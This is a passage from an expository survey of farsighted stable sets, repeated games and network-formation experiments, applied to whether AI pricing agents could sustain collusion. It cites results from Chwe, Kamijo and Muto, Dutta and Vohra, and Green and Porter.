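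The largest consistent set is again more inclusive. It contains all cartels of three, four or five firms, which make up 16 of the 32 possible outcomes, counting the absence of a cartel. Three-firm cartels are in the set because the two outsiders are cautious. They earn 150.9 each and could get 166.7 each by joining together, but another firm might then leave the full cartel for good, leaving them with 148.8 each in a four-firm cartel. When the cartel has only two firms, the three outsiders earn 135.6 each, and if they join together, every stable outcome that could follow gives them at least 148.8. The set therefore excludes two-firm cartels, and it also excludes smaller ones.

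Foresight matters more in larger industries. If the example has 100 firms instead of five, myopic firms would stop at a cartel of three, but Kamijo and Muto's conditions imply that a farsighted stable cartel has at least 74 members and that the largest consistent set contains only cartels with at least 54.

### The prisoner's dilemma with many players

In the cartel model, the first few firms gain by joining even if nobody follows. Pricing agents that have no agreed quotas and can undercut at any time are closer to players in a prisoner's dilemma, who do worse by cooperating whatever the others do.

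The two-seller dilemma extends easily to more players. Let each player start with 1, and let a player that cooperates give up 1 and add 4 to the payoff of every other player. If h players cooperate, each cooperator gets 4(h − 1) and each defector gets 1 + 4h. With five players this gives:

| Cooperators | Each cooperator gets | Each defector gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 |
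| 3 | 8 | 13 |
| 4 | 12 | 17 |
| 5 | 16 | – |

In 2005, Suzuki and Muto extended their earlier analysis to many players who can move together. Kamijo and Muto report that the result resembles the one for cartels. Every efficient and individually rational outcome is a farsighted stable set by itself, and there are no other farsighted stable sets except in degenerate cases. In the five-player example, the efficient and individually rational outcomes are those with four or five cooperators. Under further conditions, the largest consistent set contains every individually rational outcome, including inefficient ones.

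Nakanishi (2007), in *Purely Noncooperative Farsighted Stable Set in an n-Player Prisoners' Dilemma*, studies the same game but allows only individual moves. He proves that there is then exactly one farsighted stable set, and that it always contains the outcome in which everybody defects and at least one efficient outcome. Starting from zero, each next stable number of cooperators is the smallest at which a cooperator gets more than a defector does at the previous stable number.

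For the five players, the rule gives 0, 2 and 4 as the stable numbers of cooperators. If all five cooperate, one player can defect and raise its payoff from 16 to 17, expecting the other four to keep cooperating. If a second player defected, a third would follow to get 9 instead of 8, and the second player's payoff would end up at 9, down from 12. With 2 or 4 cooperators, players keep cooperating because a defection would lead to the next lower stable number. Full cooperation is not stable in this example, though it can be with other payoffs.

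Mutual defection survives because, with individual moves, no chain of indirect dominance contains a switch from defection to cooperation. Nakanishi proves this by considering the last player in a chain to make such a switch. This player gains only if the chain ends with more cooperators than there were before its move. Since nobody after it switches to cooperation, the chain would have to end with its move. But a lone switch to cooperation always lowers the payoff of the player that makes it.

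As with two sellers, once cooperation has fallen to a lower stable level, foresight gives no single player a reason to start restoring it.

### How much depends on joint moves

According to *Farsighted Stable Sets of Tariff Games*, the message of Suzuki and Muto's many-player paper and Kamijo and Muto's cartel paper is that farsightedness is the key to efficiency. The comparison with individual moves suggests that this overstates the role of foresight. The table below applies the published results to the two five-player examples.

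| Assumption | Stable cartel sizes | Stable numbers of cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic players, individual moves | 3 | 0 |
| Farsighted stable set, individual moves | 3 and 5, in the same set | 0, 2 and 4, in the same set |
| Farsighted stable sets, joint moves | 4 or 5, each cartel a set by itself | 4 or 5, each outcome a set by itself |

The second row differs from the first only by adding foresight. Larger cartels and higher levels of cooperation become stable, but the myopic outcomes remain stable too. The myopic outcomes stop being stable only in the third row, where players can also move together. The two firms outside a three-firm cartel can then join together, and five defectors can all start cooperating at once. In these games, the farsighted stable set predicts only efficient collusion because players have foresight and can also make joint moves.

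The joint move can also be an agreement on price instead of a joint entry or exit. In a second model, Kamijo and Nakanishi again let firms enter and leave only one at a time, but the cartel's members can unanimously agree on any price instead of automatically charging the most profitable one. Each farsighted stable set again consists of a single efficient outcome, in which the cartel charges the price that maximises its joint profit. Kamijo and Nakanishi find this result somewhat surprising.

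The cartel can use its price to force outsiders in. If three of the five firms are in the cartel, they can cut the price almost to zero, so that the two outsiders earn next to nothing. The outsiders then join one after the other, and the full cartel raises the price to 0.667. The original members' earnings rise from 137.4 to 166.7. In Diamantoudi's model, the fifth firm refused to join because it would have had to give up 177.2, but at the low price it has almost nothing to give up.

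The members must be willing to earn almost nothing until the last outsider joins. In the theory they are, because they care only about final profits. But they must also change the price together, and pricing agents may have no way to agree to do so.

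## Objections to the theory's account of expectations

In the five-firm example, four firms are willing to dissolve their cartel at a loss because they expect all five firms to form the full cartel afterwards. Chwe's definitions require only that this chain of moves could happen and that every firm that moves prefers the final outcome. The firms need no reason to expect this chain instead of another. Later theorists objected to this and to the power that Harsanyi's version gives a coalition over everyone else's payoffs. Their objections can change which outcomes count as stable.

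### Maximality

Maximality requires each coalition in a chain to make its best available move, not merely a profitable one. Neither the farsighted stable set nor the largest consistent set requires this. Dutta and Vohra show the consequences with two small games, whose payoffs appear in *Coalition formation and history dependence* (Dutta and Vartiainen, 2020). In both games, player 1 can move from outcome a to b, and player 2 can then move from b to c or d, where play ends.

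| Outcome | Payoffs in game 1 | Payoffs in game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| b | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| c | 10, 10 | 2, 20 |
| d | 0, 20 | −2, 4 |

In game 1, c indirectly dominates a, because both players gain if player 1 moves to b and player 2 continues to c. The farsighted stable set therefore contains c and d but not a. But at b, player 2 would choose d and get 20 instead of 10, which leaves player 1 with 0. If player 1 foresees this, it stays at a. The largest consistent set more sensibly includes a, because play might end at d.

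In game 2, player 2 prefers c to d, so player 1 can safely leave a and raise its payoff from 1 to 2. The farsighted stable set now correctly excludes a. The largest consistent set still includes it because, under that concept, the mere possibility of d deters player 1, even though player 2 would lose 16 by choosing d over c.

A cautious seller could make the same mistake about a price war that its rival has no interest in starting. This can't happen in the two-price dilemma with individual moves, because a seller that has been undercut has only one possible reply, which raises its payoff.

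### Consistency

Different coalitions may also rely on different forecasts of what will happen at the same point. In Dutta and Vohra's example, one coalition can move from a to c and another can move from b to c. At c, player 3 chooses between d and e, either of which ends play. The first coalition gains only if player 3 chooses e, and the second only if player 3 chooses d.

The farsighted stable set is {d, e}. It excludes a because player 3 might choose e, and it excludes b because player 3 might choose d. The largest consistent set includes both a and b, which again requires two incompatible forecasts. Under a single forecast, exactly one of them is stable, a if everyone expects player 3 to choose d and b if everyone expects e.

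The problem also arises in ordinary bargaining. Suppose three players can divide 1 among themselves, and any agreement needs player 1 and at least one of the others. In one farsighted stable set, player 1 always gets 0.4, and players 2 and 3 divide the remaining 0.6 in every possible way. The division (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) is outside this set because players 2 and 3 can leave together, reducing everyone's share to 0, if they expect all three to then settle on (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). They can also leave (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) together if they expect (0.4, 0.2, 0.4).

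But both walkouts lead to the same breakdown. To justify both, a single forecast would have to give players 2 and 3 more than 0.3 each, and they have only 0.6 to share. When Dutta and Vohra require a common forecast, they get a stable set with just three divisions: (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.7, 0, 0.3).

### Stable sets with rational expectations

Dutta and Vohra's repair is to make the forecast part of the theory. For every outcome, the forecast names the coalition that will move next and the outcome it will choose, or it predicts that nobody will move. All players share this forecast, which depends only on the current outcome and always leads to a stopping point in the end. The forecast is rational if it meets three conditions:

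- No coalition can gain by leaving a stopping point, given what the forecast predicts after its move.
- From any other outcome, every coalition that moves along the predicted path prefers the end of the path to the outcome it leaves.
- No coalition that is due to move has another move that would lead, according to the forecast, to an end that all its members prefer.

The stopping points of such a forecast form a rational expectations farsighted stable set. This set is {a, c, d} in game 1 and {c, d} in game 2. The three-player pairing game that has no farsighted stable set also has no rational expectations farsighted stable set.

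Theorists also disagree about who may interfere with a predicted move. In Dutta and Vohra's strong version, the third condition also covers any coalition that shares a member with the one due to move, since that member could refuse to take part. *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set* (Ray and Vohra 2019) goes further. Its working-paper version (Vohra and Ray 2018) defines absolute maximality, which requires that no coalition be able to gain by stepping in.

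The choice of test matters for collusion. In the two-price dilemma with individual moves, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable. If the first seller undercuts, the forecast is that its rival will follow, leaving the first seller with 1. The rival has no better move, so the stable set passes Dutta and Vohra's tests, including the strong one. But the first seller could raise its price again before the rival reacts and get 4 instead of 1, so the set fails the test of absolute maximality.

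The same thing happens in the five-firm cartel model when firms move one at a time. A firm that has left the full cartel would do better to return at once and earn 166.7 than to wait for others to leave, after which it would earn at most 150.9. (Both results follow from the definitions but do not appear in the published papers.) The outcome can therefore depend on who moves first, which the theory does not specify.

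### Coalitional sovereignty

The bankrupt firm's small creditor could decide how the others shared the money because Harsanyi let a coalition choose the payoffs of players outside it. Ray and Vohra trace this power to a notational convenience. Von Neumann and Morgenstern described every outcome by a full list of payoffs, including those of players who took no part in the move. This notation is harmless when coalitions look only one step ahead, since they care only about their own payoffs. When they look further ahead, the outsiders' payoffs matter because they determine who will move next.

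Suppose three players can earn 3 together, any two can earn 1 without the third, and a single player earns nothing. If they divide the 3 equally, every pair gets 2, twice what it could earn by itself, so no group has a reason to leave. Yet under Harsanyi's rule, player 3 can obtain 2 in three steps:

1. Player 3 gives everything to player 1, which leads to (3, 0, 0).
2. Player 2 gives everything to player 3, which leads to (0, 0, 3).
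3. Players 1 and 2 take ½ each and assign 2 to player 3, which leads to (½, ½, 2).

Everyone who moves prefers the final division to the one they leave, so (½, ½, 2) indirectly dominates the equal division. But players 1 and 2 together can earn only 1 without player 3, and player 3 can earn nothing alone, so player 3's payoff of 2 has no source.

The example is not unusual. Ray and Vohra cite a theorem by Béal and colleagues that implies Harsanyi's version excludes every division that gives each smaller group strictly more than it could earn on its own. Harsanyi's version can also give a positive payoff to a player who contributes nothing.

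In Ray and Vohra's repair, an outcome specifies which coalitions exist as well as what everyone gets. A coalition that moves can reorganize itself and divide what it can earn. Groups with no members in that coalition keep their membership and their payoffs. The equal division is then a farsighted stable set by itself.

Firms in the price-leadership model never had the power that Ray and Vohra object to. But their correction doesn't fit the model exactly, because a firm that joins or leaves the cartel changes the price and therefore every other firm's profit.

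### Stable sets with a single payoff

Requiring maximality and consistency does not rule out a farsighted stable set if each player's payoff is the same at every outcome in the set. Dutta and Vohra prove that such a set also meets their strong rational-expectations conditions. To construct the forecast, they sort the outcomes outside the set by the minimum number of steps it takes to reach the set through a chain of willing moves. The forecast is that each move brings play one step closer to the set. Nobody can gain by choosing a different move, because every path ends with the same payoffs.

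The proof works for any game described by players, outcomes, payoffs and possible moves, so it applies to the price-leadership model when firms can move together. Kamijo and Muto showed that every farsighted stable set in that model consists of one efficient cartel, so each set has only one list of payoffs. In the five-firm example, the full cartel and each of the five four-firm cartels therefore pass, and they also pass the test of absolute maximality for the same reason.

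The stricter conditions therefore rule out none of the six, and they do not help identical firms settle who stays outside.

### Remembering who deviated

A forecast that depends only on the current outcome cannot single out the player who caused it. Dutta and Vartiainen drop this restriction and show how much it matters in a game with three players:

| Outcome | Payoffs | Possible moves |
|---|---|---|
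| a | 3, 3, 3 | Any two players can move to b |
| b | 0, 0, 0 | Players 1 and 2 can move to c, 1 and 3 to d, 2 and 3 to e |
| c | 4, 4, 0 | None |
| d | 4, 0, 4 | None |
| e | 0, 4, 4 | None |

If the forecast at b doesn't depend on what happened earlier, it specifies one pair, for example players 1 and 2. These two then gain by leaving a, since they expect to get 4 each. The same holds whichever pair the forecast specifies, so a is unstable even though it gives the players the highest total payoff.

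With memory, the players' expectations can depend on which deviation occurred. If players 1 and 2 leave a, players 2 and 3 then move to e, and player 1 gets nothing. Player 1 foresees this and refuses to deviate. Similar forecasts deter the other two pairs, so a becomes stable. The punishment is credible because players 2 and 3 both gain from carrying it out.

Dutta and Vartiainen prove that every game with finitely many outcomes has at least one stable set of this history-dependent kind. Each such set lies inside Chwe's largest consistent set, but it can be smaller. In game 2 above, it excludes a because player 2 would never choose d. Letting expectations depend on history therefore keeps some of the deterrents Chwe relied on and eliminates threats that nobody would carry out. It also makes the theory's predictions less precise, because far more outcomes can be stable.

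Vohra and Ray also use memory to show that many larger farsighted stable sets satisfy absolute maximality. Their theorem requires two properties:

- If a player gets more at one stable outcome than at another, the set contains an outcome that gives this player no more than the lower payoff and everyone else at least as much as the first outcome did.
- No coalition that exists at one stable outcome has members who are all better off there than at another stable outcome.

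The first property lets the other players punish a deviator without lowering their own payoffs. However, the proof relied on a lemma that is false as stated. The lemma was that any chain of willing moves can be rewritten so that no player moves more than once before the last step.

*Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set Revisited* (Newton, 2020) gives a counterexample to the lemma and a condition that restores it. The condition is that when some members leave a group, the new coalitions and payoffs of those who remain must not depend on players outside the group. *Corrigendum to "Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set"* (Newton, 2021) confirms that the lemma holds under alternative conditions consistent with coalitional sovereignty.

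The correction doesn't affect the one-cartel sets, because Dutta and Vohra's proof for single payoffs doesn't use the lemma. Vohra and Ray's general theorem assumes that a move leaves the payoffs of uninvolved groups unchanged, so it would not cover the cartel model in any case.

### Players with different forecasts

All these repairs assume that the players agree about what will happen next. In *Farsighted stability with heterogeneous expectations*, Bloch and van den Nouweland (2020) let each player have its own forecast and find that many more outcomes can then count as stable. An outcome counts as stable if at least one player has a forecast that meets certain rationality conditions and leads to it from every other outcome.

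In an earlier version, Bloch and van den Nouweland (2017) apply this idea to the three-player pairing game. Each player expects the pairings to keep changing until its own favorite forms. Player 1 expects to end up with player 2, player 2 with player 3, and player 3 with player 1. Each player is therefore willing to make the moves that the others expect. Each of the three pairings is stable according to one player's forecast.

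This is a weak sense of stability. When players 1 and 2 are paired, player 1 expects the pairing to last, but players 2 and 3 are both willing to pair up instead. The same is true of the other two pairings, so if the players acted on these forecasts, play would never settle. On durability, the example is more useful as a warning that players can fail to reach a lasting arrangement even when they all look ahead.

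### What a shared forecast would require of AI agents

The rational-expectations conditions require all the AI agents to have the same forecast of how the others will react, even at outcomes that rarely or never occur. In the simulations of Calvano and colleagues, the forecast would have to include the next move from each of the 225 price combinations, although a pair of agents that has settled on high prices visits few of them. The high price depends on what the agents expect to happen at low prices, which they may have little recent experience of.

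Calvano and colleagues' agents also remember only the last period's prices. They can identify a seller that has just undercut its rival, but once both prices are low, they cannot tell who started the price war, so they could not carry out a punishment that depends on knowing who started it.

The agents need not all be farsighted. *Existence of myopic-farsighted stable sets in matching markets* (2026) proves that a rational-expectations stable set exists in matching markets with a mixture of myopic and farsighted agents. Each farsighted agent gets the same payoff at every outcome in the set. Pricing is a different kind of game, but it could involve a similar mixture if one firm uses a simple learning program and its rival uses a language model.

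Two copies of the same language model might make similar forecasts because they share their training. If so, a firm that replaced its copy with a different model could end the collusion, even if the new model looked just as far ahead, because the two agents might then have different expectations about how the profit would be divided after a price war.

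## Repeated play: gains along the way, patience and speed of reaction

The repairs to Chwe's theory change what players expect, but players still receive a single payoff, at the final outcome. Pricing agents earn money in every period, so a seller that undercuts its rival keeps what it earns before the rival reacts. Repeated games account for these earnings because the same players play the same one-shot game repeatedly, and each player adds up its payoffs over time.

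### How slow a reaction can be

Suppose two sellers are at CC, the outcome of the dilemma in which both keep their prices high and earn 4. One of them undercuts. Its rival needs L periods to notice and respond, and after that both keep their prices low forever. The undercutter earns 5 for L periods and then 1 in every later period. With a discount factor of δ, this is worth as much as a constant payoff of

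5(1 − δᴸ) + 1 · δᴸ = 5 − 4δᴸ

in every period. Keeping the high price is worth 4, so undercutting does not pay if

δᴸ ≥ 1/4.

For a discount factor of 0.95, L can be at most 27, since 0.95²⁷ is just above 0.25 and 0.95²⁸ is about 0.24.

The undercutter's final payoff has a weight of δᴸ, and its temporary profit has a weight of 1 − δᴸ. Chwe's theory in effect sets δᴸ to 1. If the undercutter is very patient or the reaction is very fast, δᴸ is close to 1, and the undercutter just compares 4 with 1, as it does in Chwe's theory when sellers move individually.

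The more undercutting pays, the sooner the rival has to respond. If undercutting pays D instead of 5, the condition becomes δᴸ ≥ (D − 4)/(D − 1). With D = 10, the rival has to respond within 7 periods instead of 27.

These numbers depend on how long a period is. Suppose the sellers value next year's profit at 0.95 of this year's, and a rival takes a month to respond. The undercutter's temporary profit then has a weight of 0.4 percent. Undercutting would be worthwhile in the dilemma only if that weight were more than 75 percent. A human manager who takes a month to respond is therefore already fast enough, and a program that responds within a minute only reduces the weight further.

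Speed matters more when the future is uncertain, because the discount factor must also include the chance that the relationship continues. Suppose that each week there is a one-in-five chance that a firm replaces its agent, after which prices no longer depend on past play. The weekly discount factor is then at most 0.8, and a response must come within six weeks to deter undercutting. If both sellers know which period will be the last, they cannot sustain collusion. Nothing deters undercutting in the last period, so undercutting in the period before it puts no future cooperation at risk, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. As Suzuki and Muto note, mutual defection is then the only equilibrium.

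### The folk theorem

The threat of a permanent price war is credible against individual sellers, since neither gains by raising its price alone. The same kind of threat can support many other arrangements. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any combination of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself. (Game theorists call it a folk theorem because they all knew it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it.)

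In the dilemma, each seller can guarantee itself 1, so patient sellers can keep their prices high forever in equilibrium and earn 4 each. They can also alternate between both keeping prices high and only the first seller doing so, which gives the first seller about 2 on average and the second about 4.5. In other equilibria, they endlessly repeat ten periods of high prices followed by ten of low prices, or both keep their prices low forever.

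The theorem is therefore of little use for predicting whether collusion will last. The same two sellers, with the same patience and speed of reaction, may collude permanently, on and off, or never. There are also folk theorems for learning algorithms.

### Forgiveness weakens the threat

During a permanent price war, both sellers earn 1 although they could earn 4. If they can talk or otherwise coordinate, both gain by agreeing to end the war. Game theorists call this renegotiation. But a seller that expects to be forgiven immediately will undercut, because it earns 5 for a while and then 4 again.

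Even a delayed return to high prices weakens deterrence. If the price war lasts k periods, the condition becomes δᴸ(4 − 3δᵏ) ≥ 1. For a discount factor of 0.95, this gives:

| Length of the price war | Slowest reaction that still deters |
|---|---|
| 1 period | 2 periods |
| 5 periods | 10 periods |
| 10 periods | 15 periods |
| 20 periods | 20 periods |
| Permanent | 27 periods |

Chwe's joint moves have a similar effect, because they lead an undercutter back to CC. In Chwe's theory, an agent won't undercut if it expects only to break even, but that is only because the theory leaves out the 5 it earns before returning to CC. If that profit counts, the price war has to last long enough to cancel it.

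Theorists have proposed several definitions of an equilibrium that survives renegotiation. Suzuki and Muto point out that many of these definitions allow inefficient outcomes in the dilemma, whereas farsighted stable sets with joint moves essentially exclude them.

Ali and Liu (2019), in *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, give groups a more limited power. A group can deviate together in the current period, but it cannot change what everyone expects to happen afterwards. This is already enough to rule out any punishment that treats the two sellers alike. Let w be the lowest average payoff that such a punishment could give each of them. The sellers could jointly raise their prices for one period, earn 4, and get at least w from then on. They will therefore carry out the punishment only if

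w ≥ (1 − δ) · 4 + δw,

which means that w must be at least 4. But a punishment that leaves both sellers with 4 deters nobody. Permanent mutual defection, the standard threat in textbook accounts of collusion, thus fails at every discount factor.

Unequal punishments can still work. For example, the undercutter might have to keep its price high for one period while its rival undercuts, before both return to CC. The undercutter then earns 5, 0 and 4 in the first three periods, instead of 4 in each. In the dilemma, a discount factor of 1/4 is enough both to deter undercutting and to make the undercutter accept its punishment. The rival has no reason to forgive early, because it earns 5 while the punishment lasts.

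Ali and Liu prove a general version of this. For each group that might deviate, the players choose one member as a scapegoat and threaten to punish it as if it had acted alone, so that member refuses to take part. If players are patient and no two of them have perfectly aligned interests, deterring groups is no harder than deterring individuals.

A scapegoat scheme requires the sellers to remember enough to tell a new offence from the punishment for an earlier one. In the two-price dilemma, agents that remember only the last period's prices cannot do this when only the second seller undercuts, because that outcome could be either. With 15 prices to choose from, they could in principle reserve one for punishment, but both would have to learn what it means.

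### Coalitions in real time

Several theories combine coalitions like Chwe's with payoffs over time. *Coalition formation as a dynamic process* (Konishi and Ray, 2003) keeps Chwe's outcomes and possible moves, but players earn the current outcome's payoffs in every period. All players share a forecast of the next move, which may involve chance. A coalition moves only if the move doesn't reduce any member's discounted future payoffs. Players are myopic when the discount factor is 0 and become as farsighted as Chwe's as it approaches 1.

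Konishi and Ray prove that if players are patient enough, the forecast is deterministic, and play always reaches a resting point, then every resting point lies in the largest consistent set.

In one such forecast for the dilemma, the rival matches an undercut and both sellers then raise their prices together. The undercutter earns 5, then 1, then 4 again, so CC is a resting point if 5 + δ ≤ 4 + 4δ, or δ ≥ 1/3. If undercutting earns D instead of 5, the condition becomes D ≤ 4 + 3δ, so even the most patient sellers undercut when D is 7 or more. The largest consistent set with joint moves still contains only CC for such D, because it does not depend on the size of the temporary gain. A permanent price war would still deter patient sellers, but the war in this forecast lasts only one period.

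The same patience also allows less stable behavior. With the original payoffs and a discount factor of 0.95, Konishi and Ray's conditions permit a second equilibrium, in which each seller undercuts with a probability of about 0.2 in every period at CC. The undercutting lasts one period and is followed by a one-period price war, after which both sellers always raise their prices again. High prices last two and a half periods on average, and each seller earns about 3 per period instead of 4.

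In other versions of the dilemma, the price war is permanent. This can happen if a seller that alone keeps its price high loses somewhat more than 9 per period instead of earning 0. Both sellers would prefer lasting cooperation, but they correctly expect any return to high prices to set off a race to undercut, in which one of them would suffer that loss. They therefore stay at low prices, however farsighted they are.

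Konishi and Ray also analyze the three-player pairing game that has no farsighted stable set. If each player gets 2 with their favorite partner, 1 with the other and 0 alone, the partners change every period. If the second-best partner is worth 1.8 instead of 1, and the discount factor is 0.95, Konishi and Ray's formula implies that a pairing lasts about 150 periods on average. Theories of farsighted coalitions rarely give a duration. The duration here depends on the exact payoffs, which Chwe's theory doesn't use.

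In their model, the next move depends only on the current outcome. *Dynamic coalitional equilibrium* (Vartiainen, 2011) lets it depend on the past as well, and any of the three pairings can then last. As in Dutta and Vartiainen's three-player game, the response to a breach leaves one of the two deviators with nothing. Here, this happens because its new partner immediately leaves it for the third player. The players need to remember only whether the current pairing resulted from a breach or from the response to one. Ali and Liu get the same result when players receive payoffs in every period and the discount factor is at least 1/2.

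As with Dutta and Vartiainen's stable sets, at least one of Vartiainen's equilibria always exists if the number of outcomes is finite, and the resting points lie within the largest consistent set. In the dilemma with joint moves, the only resting point is CC. But Vartiainen's players care only about the final outcome or, in the real-time version, about their average payoff over an unlimited future. A temporary gain doesn't affect this average, so the result doesn't show that CC would remain a resting point when sellers discount the future.

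*A Farsighted Stable Set for Partition Function Games* (Chander, 2015) connects farsighted stable sets to repeated negotiation. In each round, players announce which coalition they want to join, and the members of a coalition can still call it off. If all players remain single, they negotiate again. Once any coalition forms, the game ends and the arrangement is permanent. Chander proves that a farsighted stable set can be an equilibrium outcome if players are patient enough and its payoffs are strictly better than certain alternatives.

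The proof shows how negotiation can prevent free riding. If only some of the players agree to form a coalition, they call it off because they expect to do better once everyone joins in a later round. In the five-firm example, each firm earns 148.8 in a four-firm cartel and 166.7 in the full cartel. If a round without agreement pays nothing, four firms would rather wait for the fifth when the discount factor is above about 0.89, so the fifth can't profit by staying out.

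This is weak support for applying farsighted stable sets to pricing agents, because Chander's game repeats only the negotiation. Firms in that game cannot leave a cartel once it has formed, whereas a pricing agent can undercut in any period.

### Price cuts that nobody sees

Chwe assumes that coalitions act publicly. If a seller can cut its price secretly, its rival has to rely on indirect evidence of the cut, such as a fall in the rival's own sales, which weak demand can also cause.

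Edward Green and Robert Porter published the classic model of this problem in 1984. Firms in a cartel see the market price but not each other's output, and random changes in demand also affect the price. When the price falls below a certain level, all the firms expand output for a fixed number of periods and then return to collusion. No firm cheats in equilibrium, but these price wars still happen because firms would cheat if a low price had no consequences.

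To illustrate the cost with the dilemma, suppose that bad luck makes sales collapse in 10 percent of periods even if both sellers keep their prices high, that every collapse starts a price war, and that the discount factor is 0.95.

- If undercutting always causes a collapse, a price war of one period is enough to deter it. The sellers earn an average of about 3.7 instead of 4.
- If undercutting raises the chance of a collapse only from 10 to 20 percent, each price war has to last at least six periods. The average falls to about 3.
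- If undercutting does not change the chance of a collapse, no price war can deter it, however long it lasts.

A price war may therefore help sustain collusion rather than show that it has failed. A return to high prices afterwards is better evidence that collusion is durable than an unbroken run of high prices.

Better-targeted punishments can reduce the cost. Ali and Liu cite later work showing that when monitoring is imperfect, treating players unequally can support almost efficient outcomes where equal treatment cannot.

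In Ali and Liu's analysis of labor markets, patient firms may be able to hold wages down together, or workers may be able to keep them up, if everyone can see past wages. If only the employer and the worker know a wage, the only stable outcomes are those in the core of the one-shot game, so repetition makes no difference. By analogy, a marketplace with public prices but private discounts may support less collusion than its posted prices suggest.

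### What software changes

These models do not cover software, so its effects on their conditions have to be inferred. Software most clearly improves reaction time, because a program can check a rival's posted price many times a day and respond at once. Fast reactions matter most when undercutting is very profitable or the relationship may end soon. But an agent that first has to learn how to respond may need many periods, however short each one is.

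Software should also make posted prices easier to monitor and help firms distinguish an undercut from weak demand, but it can't reveal a rival's private discounts. Faster repricing may even make indirect evidence of those discounts less reliable, because firms base each decision on fewer sales.

Patience depends mainly on the firm. Calvano and colleagues chose the discount factor in their simulations. Experiments can vary both patience and access to data. If firms replace their agents often, the effective horizon may be shorter.

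Longer memory makes it easier to punish sellers unequally. A language model given the full price history can identify which seller cut its price first, although it may not use this information. Neither speed nor memory determines which of the many possible equilibria the agents will play.

Agents that cannot communicate have no obvious way to agree to forgive each other. This makes the threat of a long price war more credible, but it also means a price war that starts by accident may be hard to end.

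## How far ahead people and language models look

Fast reactions and good records deter an agent from undercutting only if it anticipates the reaction. Players in Chwe's model consider chains of moves of any length. Economists have tested whether people do this by having them play games in which they build a network one link at a time. Two players must agree to form a link, but either can cut it alone. A link can benefit a player immediately and harm them later, or the reverse, so players' choices give some indication of how far ahead they look.

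### Experiments with people

In *Limited farsightedness in network formation* (2016), Kirchsteiger, Mantovani and colleagues put 288 students into groups of four that started without any links. At each stage a computer picked one pair at random, and those two players decided whether to form or cut the link between them. The game normally ended once all four were satisfied. Players could look up the payoffs of all 64 possible networks, and, as in Chwe's theory, only the final network earned them money.

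The payoffs gave myopic players no reason to form a first link, but farsighted players would have accepted early losses to reach a better network. Each group played one of three versions of the game three times. The versions had different farsighted stable sets, and a player could see a gain from leaving some more easily than others.

| Farsighted prediction | Shortest chain of moves that makes leaving look profitable | Games that ended there | Games that ended with no links |
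|---|---|---|---|
| All six links | None | 60% | 19% |
| Three players linked to each other, one left out | Three steps | 54% | 22% |
| All four players in a line | Two steps | 19% | 48% |

The line failed because its two middle players earned about half as much as the players at the ends. A middle player could cut a link, wait for someone to form a new one, and become an end player in a different line. Players broke the line because they looked exactly two steps ahead. A myopic player would have stayed, because cutting a link brought no immediate gain. A player with unlimited foresight would also have stayed, because further moves could put that player back in the middle. Groups reached a line 42 times but finished in one only 10 times.

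Kirchsteiger and colleagues considered other explanations for the difference. Unequal payoffs can't explain it, because the second version had them too. Joint deviations by several players can't explain it either, because they could upset the prediction for the second version but not the third. But the versions differed in several ways at once, so the experiment doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the chain's length.

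An earlier version of the paper, *Myopic or Farsighted?*, appeared in 2011, before the sessions with the second and third sets of payoffs. It reported support for farsighted stability and a strong rejection of myopia.

The individual moves also suggest that players looked only a short way ahead. For most of the game, about 60 percent of the moves that changed the network were consistent with myopia. Allowing for two steps of foresight added about 15 percentage points, a third step added another 10, and further steps added very little. *Dynamics and stability of social and economic networks* (Carrillo and Gaduh, 2021) likewise found mostly myopic choices, with some subjects more sophisticated than others.

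Pricing agents earn money continuously, as did the players in *Myopic and farsighted stability in network formation games* (Teteryatnikova and Tremewan, 2019). Groups of three played 30-second rounds in which they could form or cut links at any moment, and they received the current network's payoffs every second. The two games differed only in the payoffs from a network with two links. The percentages show how often a network in place at one payment was still in place at the next.

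| Links | Payoffs in game 1 | Still there | Payoffs in game 2 | Still there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30 for each linked player, 6 for the third | 68% | Same | 89% |
| Two | 32 for the middle player, 17 for the others | 45% | 18 for the middle player, 24 for the others | 52% |
| Three | 22 each | 92% | Same | 79% |

In game 1, a linked player could raise its payoff from 30 to 32 by linking to the third player too. But the other two would then link to each other, and everyone would get 22. A player would decline to add that link only if it foresaw this.

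In game 2, a player in the complete network could cut a link and get 24 instead of 22. The middle player, left with 18, would then want to cut another link, and the player cut off would drop to 6. Only an optimistic player would take that risk. Caution was reasonable, because when a second such cut followed the first, the player who made the first came out ahead in only 45 percent of cases.

The networks that myopic players would also keep lasted longest in both games. Those that depended on foresight survived from one second to the next more than half the time, and in game 1 their survival rate rose from 63 percent in the first ten rounds to 74 percent in the last ten. They were still short-lived, since at a constant rate of 68 percent, half would be gone within two seconds, compared with about nine seconds at 92 percent.

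Chwe's largest consistent set, adapted to links between pairs, contained every network that was more likely to last than to disappear. It also contained the two-link networks of game 2, which were about equally likely to do either. The farsighted stable set left out the complete network in game 2. Chwe's solution therefore fits people's caution better than the more optimistic farsighted stable set does, even though it includes too many networks.

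### Foresight with a limit

*Stability of networks under horizon-K farsightedness*, by Herings, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch, replaces unlimited foresight with foresight of a fixed number of steps, K. A set of networks is stable if chains of at most K steps are enough to deter moves out of it, if a sequence of such chains leads into it from every other network, and if no smaller set inside it meets both conditions.

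How large K has to be depends on the game. In *Horizon-K Farsightedness in Criminal Networks*, the complete network becomes the only prediction when n criminals look n − 1 steps ahead. Four criminals would need to look three steps ahead, about as far as people looked in the network experiment, and ten would need to look nine.

Some arrangements that are stable under full foresight are not stable when foresight is limited. *Limited Farsightedness in R&D Network Formation* (Mauleon, Sempere-Monerris and Vannetelbosch, 2021) studies firms that form research alliances. Fully farsighted firms end up in two groups, one with about three quarters of the industry. With limited foresight this division is not stable, but two groups of nearly equal size are stable for any K of 2 or more. Myopic firms also form two groups of nearly equal size.

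Looking two steps ahead is enough in the two-seller dilemma with individual moves. The price-leadership cartel with joint moves requires looking further, because its members must plan to dissolve it and then rebuild it. The experiments suggest that people would often look far enough ahead for the dilemma, but much less often for the cartel.

### One short-sighted firm

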